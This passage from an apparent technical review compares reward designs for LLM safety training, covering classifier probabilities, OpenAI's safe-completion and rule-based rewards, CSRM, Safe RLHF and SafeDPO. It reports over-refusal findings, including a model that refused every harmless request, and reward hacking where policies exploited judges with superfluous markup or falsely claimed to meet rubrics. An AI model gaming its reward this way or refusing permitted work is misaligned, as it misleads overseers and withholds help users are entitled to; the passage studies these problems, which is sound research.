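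The standard benchmarks gave conflicting results for the WildGuard runs. HarmBench showed low attack success rates of 0.040 and 0.063, but harmfulness on StrongREJECT, a similar test with its own grader, rose from 0.018 before training to 0.046 and 0.031. Lee, Moon and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so the extent of the exploitation is uncertain. Even so, the reward in these runs was a probability with no threshold, so a probability can protect against exploitation only to the extent that the classifier detects it.

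### Asking a second classifier

Checking one classifier with another is of limited help because their errors overlap. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard have about as many confident misses as Jev when each classifier sets aside the same share of uncertain cases. Of the 30 harmful answers that Jev missed, Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 and WildGuard 16. If the errors were independent, Llama Guard 3 would have missed only about three of them. Updating Jev didn't help either, since the new version had 29 confident misses on the same data.

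Lee, Moon and colleagues also tried sending Jev's uncertain cases to gpt-4o-mini during training. In the audited sample, gpt-4o-mini caught seven of the nine harmful answers among these cases, but it also flagged 58 per cent of the harmless ones. Llama's refusals on the borderline prompts of OR-Bench-Hard rose from 26 to 50 per cent and from 16 to 39 per cent, without a clear gain in safety. This arrangement also can't catch harmful answers that Jev confidently labels safe, because only uncertain cases go to gpt-4o-mini.

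The audit found ten answers that Jev confidently passed but whose final human label was "harmful". Lee, Moon and colleagues later gave these answers to stronger judges. gpt-4o-mini flagged none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each flagged only one, the same one. The two human annotators also had trouble with these answers, and never both chose "harmful" for the same one. Some of what looks like a blind spot shared by all these classifiers may be cases where people haven't settled what counts as harm.

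## Rewards graded by severity or by separate rules

A classifier's probability reflects its confidence, not how much damage an answer would do, so a developer who wants a reward based on damage needs a different scorer. OpenAI has tried both a model that rates how serious a violation is and a list of yes/no questions whose answers add up to a score. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Meta trained a classifier on examples ordered by severity. All three designs did well in their developers' tests, but each changed more than the number of values the reward can take.

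### Helpfulness multiplied by safety

OpenAI wanted to fix how its model o3 handled dual-use requests, where the answer could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, o3 supplied full calculations when a prompt asked in neutral technical language for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused outright when a prompt asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

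OpenAI had trained o3 to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that replaced this in GPT-5, which scores the answer itself. One reward model gives the answer a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

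The safety score is 1 if the answer fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it contains a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline or minor violations. The helpfulness score is higher if the answer does what the user asked or helps indirectly, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative.

The scores below are invented. The binary reward pays only for answers that fully comply with the policy.

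| Answer to a dual-use question | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with one detail too many | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| General guidance within the policy | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |

If these four answers formed a GRPO group, the binary reward would give both the refusal and the guidance within the policy an advantage of +1. The product would give the guidance +1.39 and the refusal −0.76, so the model would learn to help instead of refusing. But the product would also give the answer with one detail too many an advantage of +0.49. The update would reinforce that answer, even though it breaks the policy, because its reward is above the group's average.

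Most of the change comes from the helpfulness score. If the developer rounded every safety score down to 0 or 1, only the 0.45 would become a different number, 0, and the refusal would still earn much less than the guidance.

Rewarding indirect help affects how cautious the policy is as well as how polite. Say a bare refusal earns 0.1, a failed attempt to help earns 0 and a successful one earns 0.7. Attempting then earns more on average than a bare refusal if more than one attempt in seven is safe (0.1/0.7), which is a low bar for dangerous topics. Once the policy has learned to write informative refusals that earn 0.5, more than 71 per cent of attempts must be safe for attempting to earn more (0.5/0.7).

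Without that credit, the product of the two scores would fail on plainly malicious prompts. A refusal with a helpfulness score of 0 would get a reward of 0, the same as a bomb recipe with a safety score of 0, and a group made up only of such answers would give no training signal.

### OpenAI's matched pair of models

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. They then sampled four answers from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and had a reasoning model grade them.

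The safe-completion model gave more safe answers than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts, and the two were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts. Yuan and colleagues also had a grader score helpfulness from 1 to 4, and they averaged the scores over safe answers only. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a full point on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts may come from refusals that now include an explanation. Training rewarded these refusals, and they score 2 on the helpfulness scale, while a bare refusal scores 1.

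Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They compared GPT-5 with o3 in the same way, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched pair, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
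| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

Safe-completion training was also meant to make the remaining failures milder. In the automated grading, unsafe answers from the safe-completion model were less often of moderate or high severity. On its own, that is weak evidence of greater safety, because a model with 10 severe violations among 20 unsafe answers could halve the severe share by adding 20 mild ones. Something like this may have happened on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart and Yuan and colleagues describe the extra failures as probably minor.

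The human ratings avoid this problem because they cover all answers, safe and unsafe. The share that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was 33 per cent lower with safe-completion training, so severe failures seem to have become rarer.

On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the matched models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The released models differed much more. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7 per cent were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. It's unclear how much of that difference is due to the reward and how much to GPT-5 being a more capable model.

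Even the matched pair doesn't isolate the effect of grading. The refusal-trained model was rewarded for correctly refusing or complying, while the safe-completion model was also scored on helpfulness, so the rewards differed in more than how finely they graded safety. The safe-completion model had also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning. These showed three kinds of response (a direct answer, a limited safe answer, and a refusal with alternatives) instead of a choice between complying and refusing. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to permit general information that doesn't materially help a wrongdoer, and it isn't clear whether both models trained under the new version. Training a third model that matched the safe-completion model except for a safety score of only 0 or 1 would have measured what the intermediate values add.

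### Yes/no questions that add up to a grade

In OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues described a way to grade answers without asking any model for a grade. They observed that language models judge narrow questions more accurately than they rate a whole answer against a long policy, so they broke the policy into 21 yes/no statements, called propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language".

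The policy first determines what kind of response a prompt calls for: a brief refusal, a more empathetic one for users at risk of self-harm, or compliance. A grader model then estimates the probability that each relevant proposition is true of the answer. The total reward adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a helpfulness reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

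Here $\phi_i$ is a probability and $w_i$ is its weight. The sum also includes the probabilities of five overall classes, which range from an ideal response to one with disallowed content.

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of different quality to each training prompt. They ranked the answers by the rules and adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, the better answer in each pair scored at least 1 point more than the worse one. With at most 23 weights per kind of response, the adjustment takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

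The next table applies invented weights and probabilities to a prompt that the model should refuse.

| Answer | Refuses (+2) | Judgmental (−1) | Disallowed content (−4) | Rule score | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.5 | 2.40 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1.40 |
| Harmful answer | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 | −3.87 | 2.0 | −1.87 |

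The helpfulness model alone would score the harmful answer highest. With the rules added, the harmful answer scores below both refusals, and the two refusals get different scores, whereas a safe/unsafe verdict would treat them as equal. Many binary questions can therefore produce a finely graded reward, but this one mainly grades how the model refuses. Disallowed content is a single proposition, so an answer that slightly oversteps the policy can lose as much reward as one that gives complete instructions.

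OpenAI compared this method with a reward model trained on human ratings, and with a model trained without safety data. In the human evaluation, researchers from the team labelled the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
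| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The gap was smaller in the automated evaluation, with 94.4 for the rules and 91.1 for human ratings.

The F1 score may overstate the value of the rules to a developer worried about harm, because it counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. Even the baseline model, which had no safety training, scores higher than the one trained on human ratings. The rule-trained model scores 97.1 against the baseline's 95.8, a difference of little more than one standard error. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, Llama Guard 2 classified as safe 98.8 per cent of answers from the model trained on human ratings and 95.2 per cent from the rule-trained one. The rule-trained model was somewhat less safe, but its rate of needless refusals was much lower, at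 3.0 per cent compared with 15.3.

The human ratings also included too few examples of bad refusals. Only about a third of the harmless training prompts came with one, so the reward model hardly learned that refusing these prompts was wrong. In a first run, the model trained on the ratings refused every harmless request in the test set. Mu and colleagues added bad refusals by hand and used the corrected version as their baseline, though better data might have reduced the problem further. With rules, a developer can fix such an error by changing a proposition or a weight, without collecting new ratings.

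In ablations on a smaller policy, needless refusals increased slightly when the helpfulness score was removed on safety prompts. They also increased when the initial fine-tuning on ideal answers was skipped. Policies trained with smaller, less accurate graders refused more harmless requests. The largest grader judged propositions correctly 94 per cent of the time, and the smallest 44 per cent.

Mu and colleagues also replaced the fitted weights with evenly spaced values for the five classes, from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. This generally led to more needless refusals. Multiplying those values by ten made the policy about as safe as the one trained on human ratings, with far fewer needless refusals. They did not test replacing the rules with a single safe/unsafe verdict plus the helpfulness score, so how much the finer grading contributed is unknown here too.

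OpenAI later reversed part of the policy behind these rules. In 2024, the ideal response to a plainly harmful request was a short apology and a refusal, and the rules penalised anything more. Safe-completion training instead rewards explanations and alternatives. Scoring answers against a list of criteria, usually called a rubric, has meanwhile become common well beyond safety. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) covers systems that write a separate checklist for each prompt and others that combine rubrics with comparisons between answers.

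### Learning severity from stricter and more lenient policies

Developers also disagree about which answers count as harmful. A game studio may allow bloody fight scenes that a language school would forbid. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) presents the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), a classifier that takes the developer's written policy and the conversation as input and returns a score between 0 and 1.

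To teach severity, Jiang and colleagues had a language model divide each category of harm into subcategories and sort these from most to least severe. For violence, the order might be severed limbs, then blood, then threats. The model then wrote policies of different strictness. A strict policy would forbid all three, while a lenient one would forbid only severed limbs. They kept a pair of policies only if a statistical test showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that the strict policy flags more than 95 per cent of what the lenient one flags.

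CSRM then scores the same conversation under both policies and learns to give it a higher score under the lenient one. With $\ell$ as the logarithm of the odds that the conversation is safe, and $\sigma$ as the logistic function, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\ell_{\text{lenient}} - \ell_{\text{strict}}\right)$$

(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would train the model to do the reverse, but its reported outputs fit the order given here.) If a bloody fight scene scores 0.8 under the lenient policy and 0.3 under the strict one, the loss is 0.10, compared with 2.34 if the scores are swapped.

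Each of these pairs has the same text under different policies, but reinforcement learning has to rank different texts under one policy. CSRM's training therefore also used pairs of answers from Safe-RLHF, a dataset in which people marked the safer answer.

The severity pairs improved the ordering. On test pairs built by the same procedure from the BeaverTails dataset, CSRM chose correctly 58 per cent of the time without the severity pairs and 76 per cent with them, where guessing would give 50. The complete model reached 78 per cent and Llama Guard 3 reached 65. On similar pairs from another dataset, WildGuardMix, the complete model reached only 65 per cent, so its ranking of severity is still rough.

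### What calibration measures

If a classifier gives each answer in a set a 0.9 probability of being safe, but only 70 per cent of them are safe, its calibration error at that score is 0.2. Jiang and colleagues report a smoothed average of such errors, where lower is better.

| Classifier | BeaverTails | CoSApien | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.051 |
| CSRM without severity pairs or added policy categories | 0.056 | 0.141 | 0.057 |
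| CSRM with severity pairs only | 0.049 | 0.123 | 0.033 |
| Complete CSRM | 0.017 | 0.076 | 0.047 |

The drop in error from 0.119 to 0.017 on BeaverTails is large, but BeaverTails was part of CSRM's training data. More than half of the drop already appears in the version trained without the severity pairs or the added policy categories. The severity pairs contribute only 0.007, and the rest comes from the added categories, which teach the classifier to follow unfamiliar rules. Jiang and colleagues credit the severity pairs with most of the gain in calibration, but their own figures support that only on WildGuardMix. CoSApien, a set of custom policies that CSRM didn't train on, gives a fairer comparison with Llama Guard 3, and the error there fell by more than half.

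Calibration alone doesn't make a reward useful. If 60 per cent of a dataset is safe, a classifier that gives every answer a score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated but provides no training signal.

### Can an ordinary classifier serve as the reward?

Jiang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety classifiers can't serve as rewards during training because their probabilities cluster near 0 and 1, and that using them often leads to over-refusal. They tested this by training Mistral-7B-Instruct to follow five custom policies. They multiplied a safety score by a helpfulness score to get the reward, and changed only the source of the safety score. The table gives safety and helpfulness after online reinforcement learning.

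| Policy written for | Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | CSRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab publisher | 0.622 / 4.456 | 0.916 / 3.800 | 0.766 / 4.750 |
| Film production | 0.778 / 4.275 | 0.866 / 3.493 | 0.810 / 4.928 |
| Game development | 0.709 / 4.481 | 0.869 / 3.590 | 0.797 / 4.719 |
| Language learning | 0.709 / 4.481 | 0.931 / 3.044 | 0.825 / 4.706 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.838 / 4.528 | 0.941 / 4.115 | 0.850 / 4.893 |

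CSRM beat Llama Guard 3 on both measures for every policy. The models trained with Llama Guard 3 were quite helpful and didn't over-refuse, but they weren't safe enough. The models trained with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model, as the judge lost the most helpfulness. When Jiang and colleagues used an offline training method instead, Llama Guard 3 produced the most helpful models on all five policies, but CSRM produced safer ones.

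Llama Guard 3's results for game development and language learning are identical to three decimal places, as are the overall scores that combine safety and helpfulness. Two separate runs would almost never agree that closely, so a copying error seems likely, and at least one of these rows is probably wrong. The other three policies show the same pattern without these rows.

Llama Guard 3 was also handicapped because it learned a fixed set of rules and responds weakly when a developer supplies different ones. On DynaBench, a test of custom policies, its F1 was 0.131, compared with 0.734 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. If its scores reflect the wrong policy, a model trained on them will violate the right one, however finely graded they are.

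The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how binary and graded rewards compare. It suggests that a reward works better when the scorer can interpret the rules in force. Jiang and colleagues trained no policies with the reduced versions of CSRM, so the effect of the severity pairs on a trained model is unknown. They also didn't study whether policies learn to exploit the scores.

### The "controversial" label

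A third label is a much simpler step towards a graded reward. The Qwen Team trained one classifier to flag content readily and another to flag it sparingly, then labelled the examples on which they disagreed "controversial". The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* presents this label as a level of severity, but the procedure measures disagreement. A clear but minor violation would be labelled "unsafe", while a potentially serious answer could be labelled "controversial" if the context led only one classifier to flag it.

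The label lets a developer choose a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, or a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The Qwen Team tested the 4-billion-parameter version with and without the label on seven prompt benchmarks and seven response benchmarks. The averages below are calculated from the team's individual F1 scores.

| Version | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Without the label | 85.8 | 82.2 |
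| With the label, always strict | 85.6 | 83.1 |
| With the label, always loose | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| With the label, better mode for each benchmark | 89.4 | 83.4 |

The team's headline averages use whichever mode scores better on each benchmark. On prompts, the whole gain depends on that choice, because using either mode throughout scores slightly worse than having no third label. The benchmarks follow different policies, and the third label lets one classifier fit both strict and permissive ones. On ToxicChat, for example, F1 is 66.2 in strict mode and 80.9 in loose mode, while on Aegis it is 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode.

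The label adds about one point in strict mode when the classifier scores responses, which is what a training reward does. The Qwen Team didn't try the obvious three-level reward of 1, 0.5 and 0.

### The case against finer scales

A finer scale is useful only if the grader can tell the levels apart. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), many popular reward models are oversensitive, meaning they assign different scores to equally good answers. The paper proposes running the reward model repeatedly with parts of the network randomly switched off, and using the results to sort answers into a few clusters. All answers in a cluster get the same reward, so eight equally good answers that score between 0.81 and 0.87 would ideally fall into one cluster and produce no update. Policies trained on these coarser rewards exploited them less and performed better than policies trained on the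 original scores.

When the reward is the safety score multiplied by the helpfulness score, errors in the safety score make the reward noisier for useful answers than for refusals. An error of 0.1 in the safety score changes the reward by 0.09 for an answer with a helpfulness of 0.9, but by only 0.01 for a refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1.

Multiplying the two scores can also favor a mild violation over a safe answer. An answer with a safety score of 0.5 gets a higher reward than any fully safe answer that is less than half as helpful. In the fireworks example, the answer with one detail too many gets 0.45, which would exceed the reward for the best safe answer if that answer's helpfulness were only 0.4. This is most likely on topics where the policy permits very little, which are often the most dangerous ones. Squaring the safety score would lower the violation's reward to about 0.23, but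 it would also increase the penalty for harmless answers that the grader wrongly marks as borderline.

More levels also give a policy more ways to raise its score without improving. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a policy exploited a five-point judge by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Rubrics have a similar weakness. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the requested derivation, and the judge could still give them high scores. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias. A policy can exploit a binary judge's biases too, but doing so earns no more reward once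 an answer passes.

### Experiments that change only the number of levels

A few experiments outside safety isolate the effect of grading much better than the OpenAI and CSRM studies, and most find little difference. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) compares rewards with two, four, six and eight levels for a model that learns to locate items on a screen. The average scores were 65.1, 65.2, 65.2 and 64.8.

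In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a model that answers questions using tools scored 48.0 on average when only exact matches earned a reward, and 48.2 when partly correct answers earned partial credit. In *R3S* (2026), a model that learned to translate mathematics problems was rewarded according to whether solvers could still solve them. Accuracy was 46.8 per cent with a three-level reward and 47.4 per cent with a binary one. The binary reward depends only on whether at least one attempt succeeds, while the graded reward depends on the success rate, which is hard to estimate reliably from a few attempts.

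The results favour grading more for open-ended questions, many of them medical or scientific. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compares a true/false verdict with a 0 to 10 rating from the same judge, with the rest of the training unchanged. The rating led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons: seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable judge, and three of the other eight. Ratings also reduced ties between answers in all eight settings where ties were measured. Breaking ties seems to help when the judge is good enough to break them correctly.

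*ToolRL* (2025) reports the clearest result in favour of finer rewards. A model learning to call software tools could earn separate credit for the tool's name, its parameter names and their values. Training was less effective when the model earned credit only for getting all three right. A program can check each part exactly, so the finer reward added information without adding noise. Few important questions in safety training have answers that can be checked this exactly.

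The closest experiment in safety training is by Lee, Moon and colleagues, who compared one judge's probability with its 0/1 verdict but did not test the short scales in between.

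## Rewards learned from comparisons between answers

A developer can also draw finer distinctions than safe/unsafe by asking people, or another model, which of two answers to the same prompt is safer. The two answers and the choice between them form a preference pair. Annotators don't assign scores, because training derives the scores from many such choices.

### From choices to scores

Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score $s$ and assumes that annotators prefer answer A to answer B with probability

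$$p(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

In an invented example, three of the answers about painkillers have scores of 2 for the general advice, 0 for the slightly too detailed answer and −3 for the dangerous one. When annotators are asked which answer is safer, the model predicts that they will choose the general advice over the detailed answer 88 per cent of the time, and the detailed answer over the dangerous one 95 per cent of the time. The score gaps of 2 and 3 add up to 5, so the model also predicts that they will choose the general advice over the dangerous answer 99.3 per cent of the time. Real choices don't always fit a single scale, and when they don't, the scores can only approximate them.

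In practice the developer has the choices and needs the scores. The reward model reads each pair, scores both answers and learns to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$$

CSRM uses the same kind of loss for its severity pairs.

Comparisons can therefore separate the detailed answer from the dangerous one, whereas a binary label treats both as equally unsafe. They can also rank the safe answers. But they don't establish the point at which an answer becomes acceptable. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the differences between them and the loss unchanged, so a score of 2 could belong to an excellent answer or to the less harmful of two bad ones. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt.

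GRPO doesn't need the reward to have a zero point, because it subtracts the group's mean reward. But if all eight answers in a group are unsafe, it reinforces the least harmful of them, as it does with a probability reward. A developer who wants to block unsafe answers, or to stop pushing for safety once the policy is safe enough, needs another source for the boundary between safe and unsafe.

### A cost model with a zero point

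*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, combined comparisons with safe/unsafe labels. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, an answer that complies can rank higher for helpfulness while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

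The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the labels together train a cost model $C$, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues derive them by imagining an answer exactly on the boundary, with a cost of 0, and treating each label as a comparison with that answer.

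Suppose both answers are harmful and the cost model gives them 3 and 1. The three terms are 0.13, 0.05 and 0.31, which add up to 0.49. Lowering both costs by 2 leaves the first term at 0.13 but raises the total to 1.75, because one harmful answer now has a cost below zero, which counts as safe. The total therefore depends on the costs themselves, not only on the difference between them.

The two label terms are the usual binary classification loss, and $\sigma(C)$ is the classifier's predicted probability of harm. The cost model is in effect a safety classifier also trained on comparisons.

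### Trading cost against helpfulness

The policy must maximize reward while keeping its average cost at or below a limit. Dai and colleagues turn this into a single objective, $R - \lambda C$, where the weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. The weight rises during training while the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The rewards and costs in this table are invented.

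| Answer to a risky question | Reward | Cost | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed and harmful | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 2 | −14 |
| Useful and safe | 4 | −2 | 4.2 | 6 | 14 |
| Bare refusal | −2 | −5 | −1.5 | 3 | 23 |

In this example, the useful answer ranks first only when the weight $\lambda$ is between one third and 2. Below that range the harmful answer ranks first, and above it the refusal does.

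The refusal can earn a higher total reward than the useful answer only because the cost model, like a probability reward, scores it as even safer. The adjustable weight on the cost limits this effect by shrinking once the policy is safe enough on average.

An average also lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. One answer with a cost of 4 and two refusals with a cost of −5 average −2, which satisfies a limit of 0. Dai and colleagues first constrained the cost of every answer, but switched to the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter constraint. They instead use an adjustable constant to tighten the limit on the average. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the average. One requires a limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and the other sets a condition on the whole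 distribution of costs.

### Which part of Safe RLHF helped

Dai and colleagues applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. In each round they sampled three to six answers per prompt, had crowdworkers compare them, and trained new scorers and a new policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses.

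On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 89 and 80 per cent of comparisons.

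In one ablation, Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, and harmlessness improved much less. That output is continuous, so a 0/1 reward can't explain the gap. The result suggests that the comparisons supplied information the labels lacked. But the evidence is a single point in a plot of win rates judged by GPT-4, so it's weak support for a general claim.

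The fall to 2.45 per cent reflects separate questions, an adjustable weight and repeated rounds of fresh attacks as well as comparisons. When the weight was fixed in advance at one of seven values between 0.01 and 100, the extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones also did worse than the adjustable weight. When crowdworkers gave a single overall preference instead of separate rankings for helpfulness and safety, harmlessness again improved much less. They also agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for helpfulness and 67 per cent for safety.

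The cost models were better at telling safe answers from unsafe ones than at ranking answers by harm. Over the three rounds, they predicted the safe/unsafe label correctly for 85 to 96 per cent of test answers, but picked the more harmful answer in only 74 to 76 per cent of test pairs. Some of this gap must come from noise in the rankings, given how often the crowdworkers disagreed.

The resulting family of datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, is now a standard resource for safety training. The 2024 edition also labels each harmful answer with one of three severity levels, from minor to severe. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these levels are meant to have the same meaning on every prompt, so they could be used directly as a graded cost.

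### Binary labels without a reward model

Safe RLHF needs two scorers and a long reinforcement-learning run. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes both and uses only helpfulness comparisons and a binary safety label for each answer.

Their starting point is DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but takes an answer's score from the policy:

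$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\beta$ controls how far the policy $\pi_\theta$ may drift from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Raising the chosen answer's score means making that answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

SafeDPO edits the pairs before training.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|---|
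| Safe | Safe or unsafe | Stays as it is |
| Unsafe | Safe | Changes order, so that the safe answer becomes the chosen one |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Drops out |

An optional margin strengthens the update when one answer is safe and the other isn't.

Binary labels are enough here because of the goal that Kim and colleagues set. They require the policy never to give an unsafe answer, which is the strict constraint that Dai and colleagues relaxed to an average. The best policy under that rule is

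$$\pi^*(y) \propto \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is helpfulness. A mild insult and a bomb recipe both get a probability of zero, so knowing which is worse changes nothing. The safe answers still need an order, and the helpfulness comparisons provide it.

The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model has at least some minimum probability of giving a safe answer. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a model can always refuse. The result describes the optimum, which training on a limited dataset won't fully reach. A policy that falls short still gives some unsafe answers, and the edited pairs contain nothing that would make those answers milder. Dropping a pair of unsafe answers loses the same information that GRPO loses when every answer in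 a group gets a reward of 0.

### SafeDPO against Safe RLHF

Kim and colleagues trained both methods from the same fine-tuned version of Alpaca-7B on a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. All figures are percentages. XSTest has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones.

| Measure | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, according to a cost model | 89.0 | 96.9 |
| Safe answers, according to GPT-4 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
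| Safe answers, according to people | 93.2 | 94.3 |
| Helpful answers, according to people | 49.7 | 49.9 |
| Safe answers to harmful XSTest prompts | 84.5 | 100.0 |
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 3.2 | 12.4 |

The human ratings cover 200 answers per method, too few to show a real difference between 93.2 and 94.3 per cent. SafeDPO has a clearer safety advantage on the automated measures, but it also refused 31 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the strict rule, which makes the policy more likely to refuse any prompt that resembles a harmful one. Safe RLHF limits only the average risk, which leaves room for a little risk on such prompts. Part of SafeDPO's safety may therefore come from refusing more.

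Training took nearly ten hours with Safe RLHF, including the time to train its two scorers, and 23 minutes with SafeDPO. Kim and colleagues had to reduce Safe RLHF's batch size to fit it in memory, which may have weakened its performance somewhat.

In the paper's other runs, DPO on harmlessness comparisons alone produced safe answers only 77 per cent of the time, according to the cost model. When both answers in a pair are harmful, DPO makes the less harmful one relatively more probable but doesn't train the policy to avoid both. Adding a margin based on the safety labels raised the figure to 94 per cent, close to SafeDPO's 97. But labels don't help much if the developer uses them only to filter the data. DPO on helpfulness comparisons, minus the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe, reached only about 50 per cent. The training data apparently has to include unsafe answers in the rejected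 position.

SafeDPO's success doesn't carry over to a 0/1 reward in GRPO, because a safety-only binary reward lacks two things that SafeDPO's dataset provides. The dataset contains safe answers to many harmful prompts, so the policy doesn't have to find them by sampling, and its helpfulness comparisons train the policy to prefer good safe answers to bare refusals. The experiment does weaken the case for detailed harmlessness rankings, because people rated SafeDPO about as safe as Safe RLHF even though only Safe RLHF used them.

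### Soft labels and hard labels

A comparison can be recorded as a binary "hard" label, which shows only that answer A beat answer B, or as a graded "soft" label, which shows how confident the annotator was. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried both at Anthropic. They showed a language model two answers and one of 16 written principles, such as a request to pick the less harmful answer, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B". They used these probabilities as labels to train a preference model, which supplied the reward.

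Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels than from rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1. They judged this by the quality of the resulting policies' answers and give no figures. They suspect soft labels worked better because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

The arithmetic of the loss suggests why rounding could do harm. If the label gives A a probability $q$ of being better, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of

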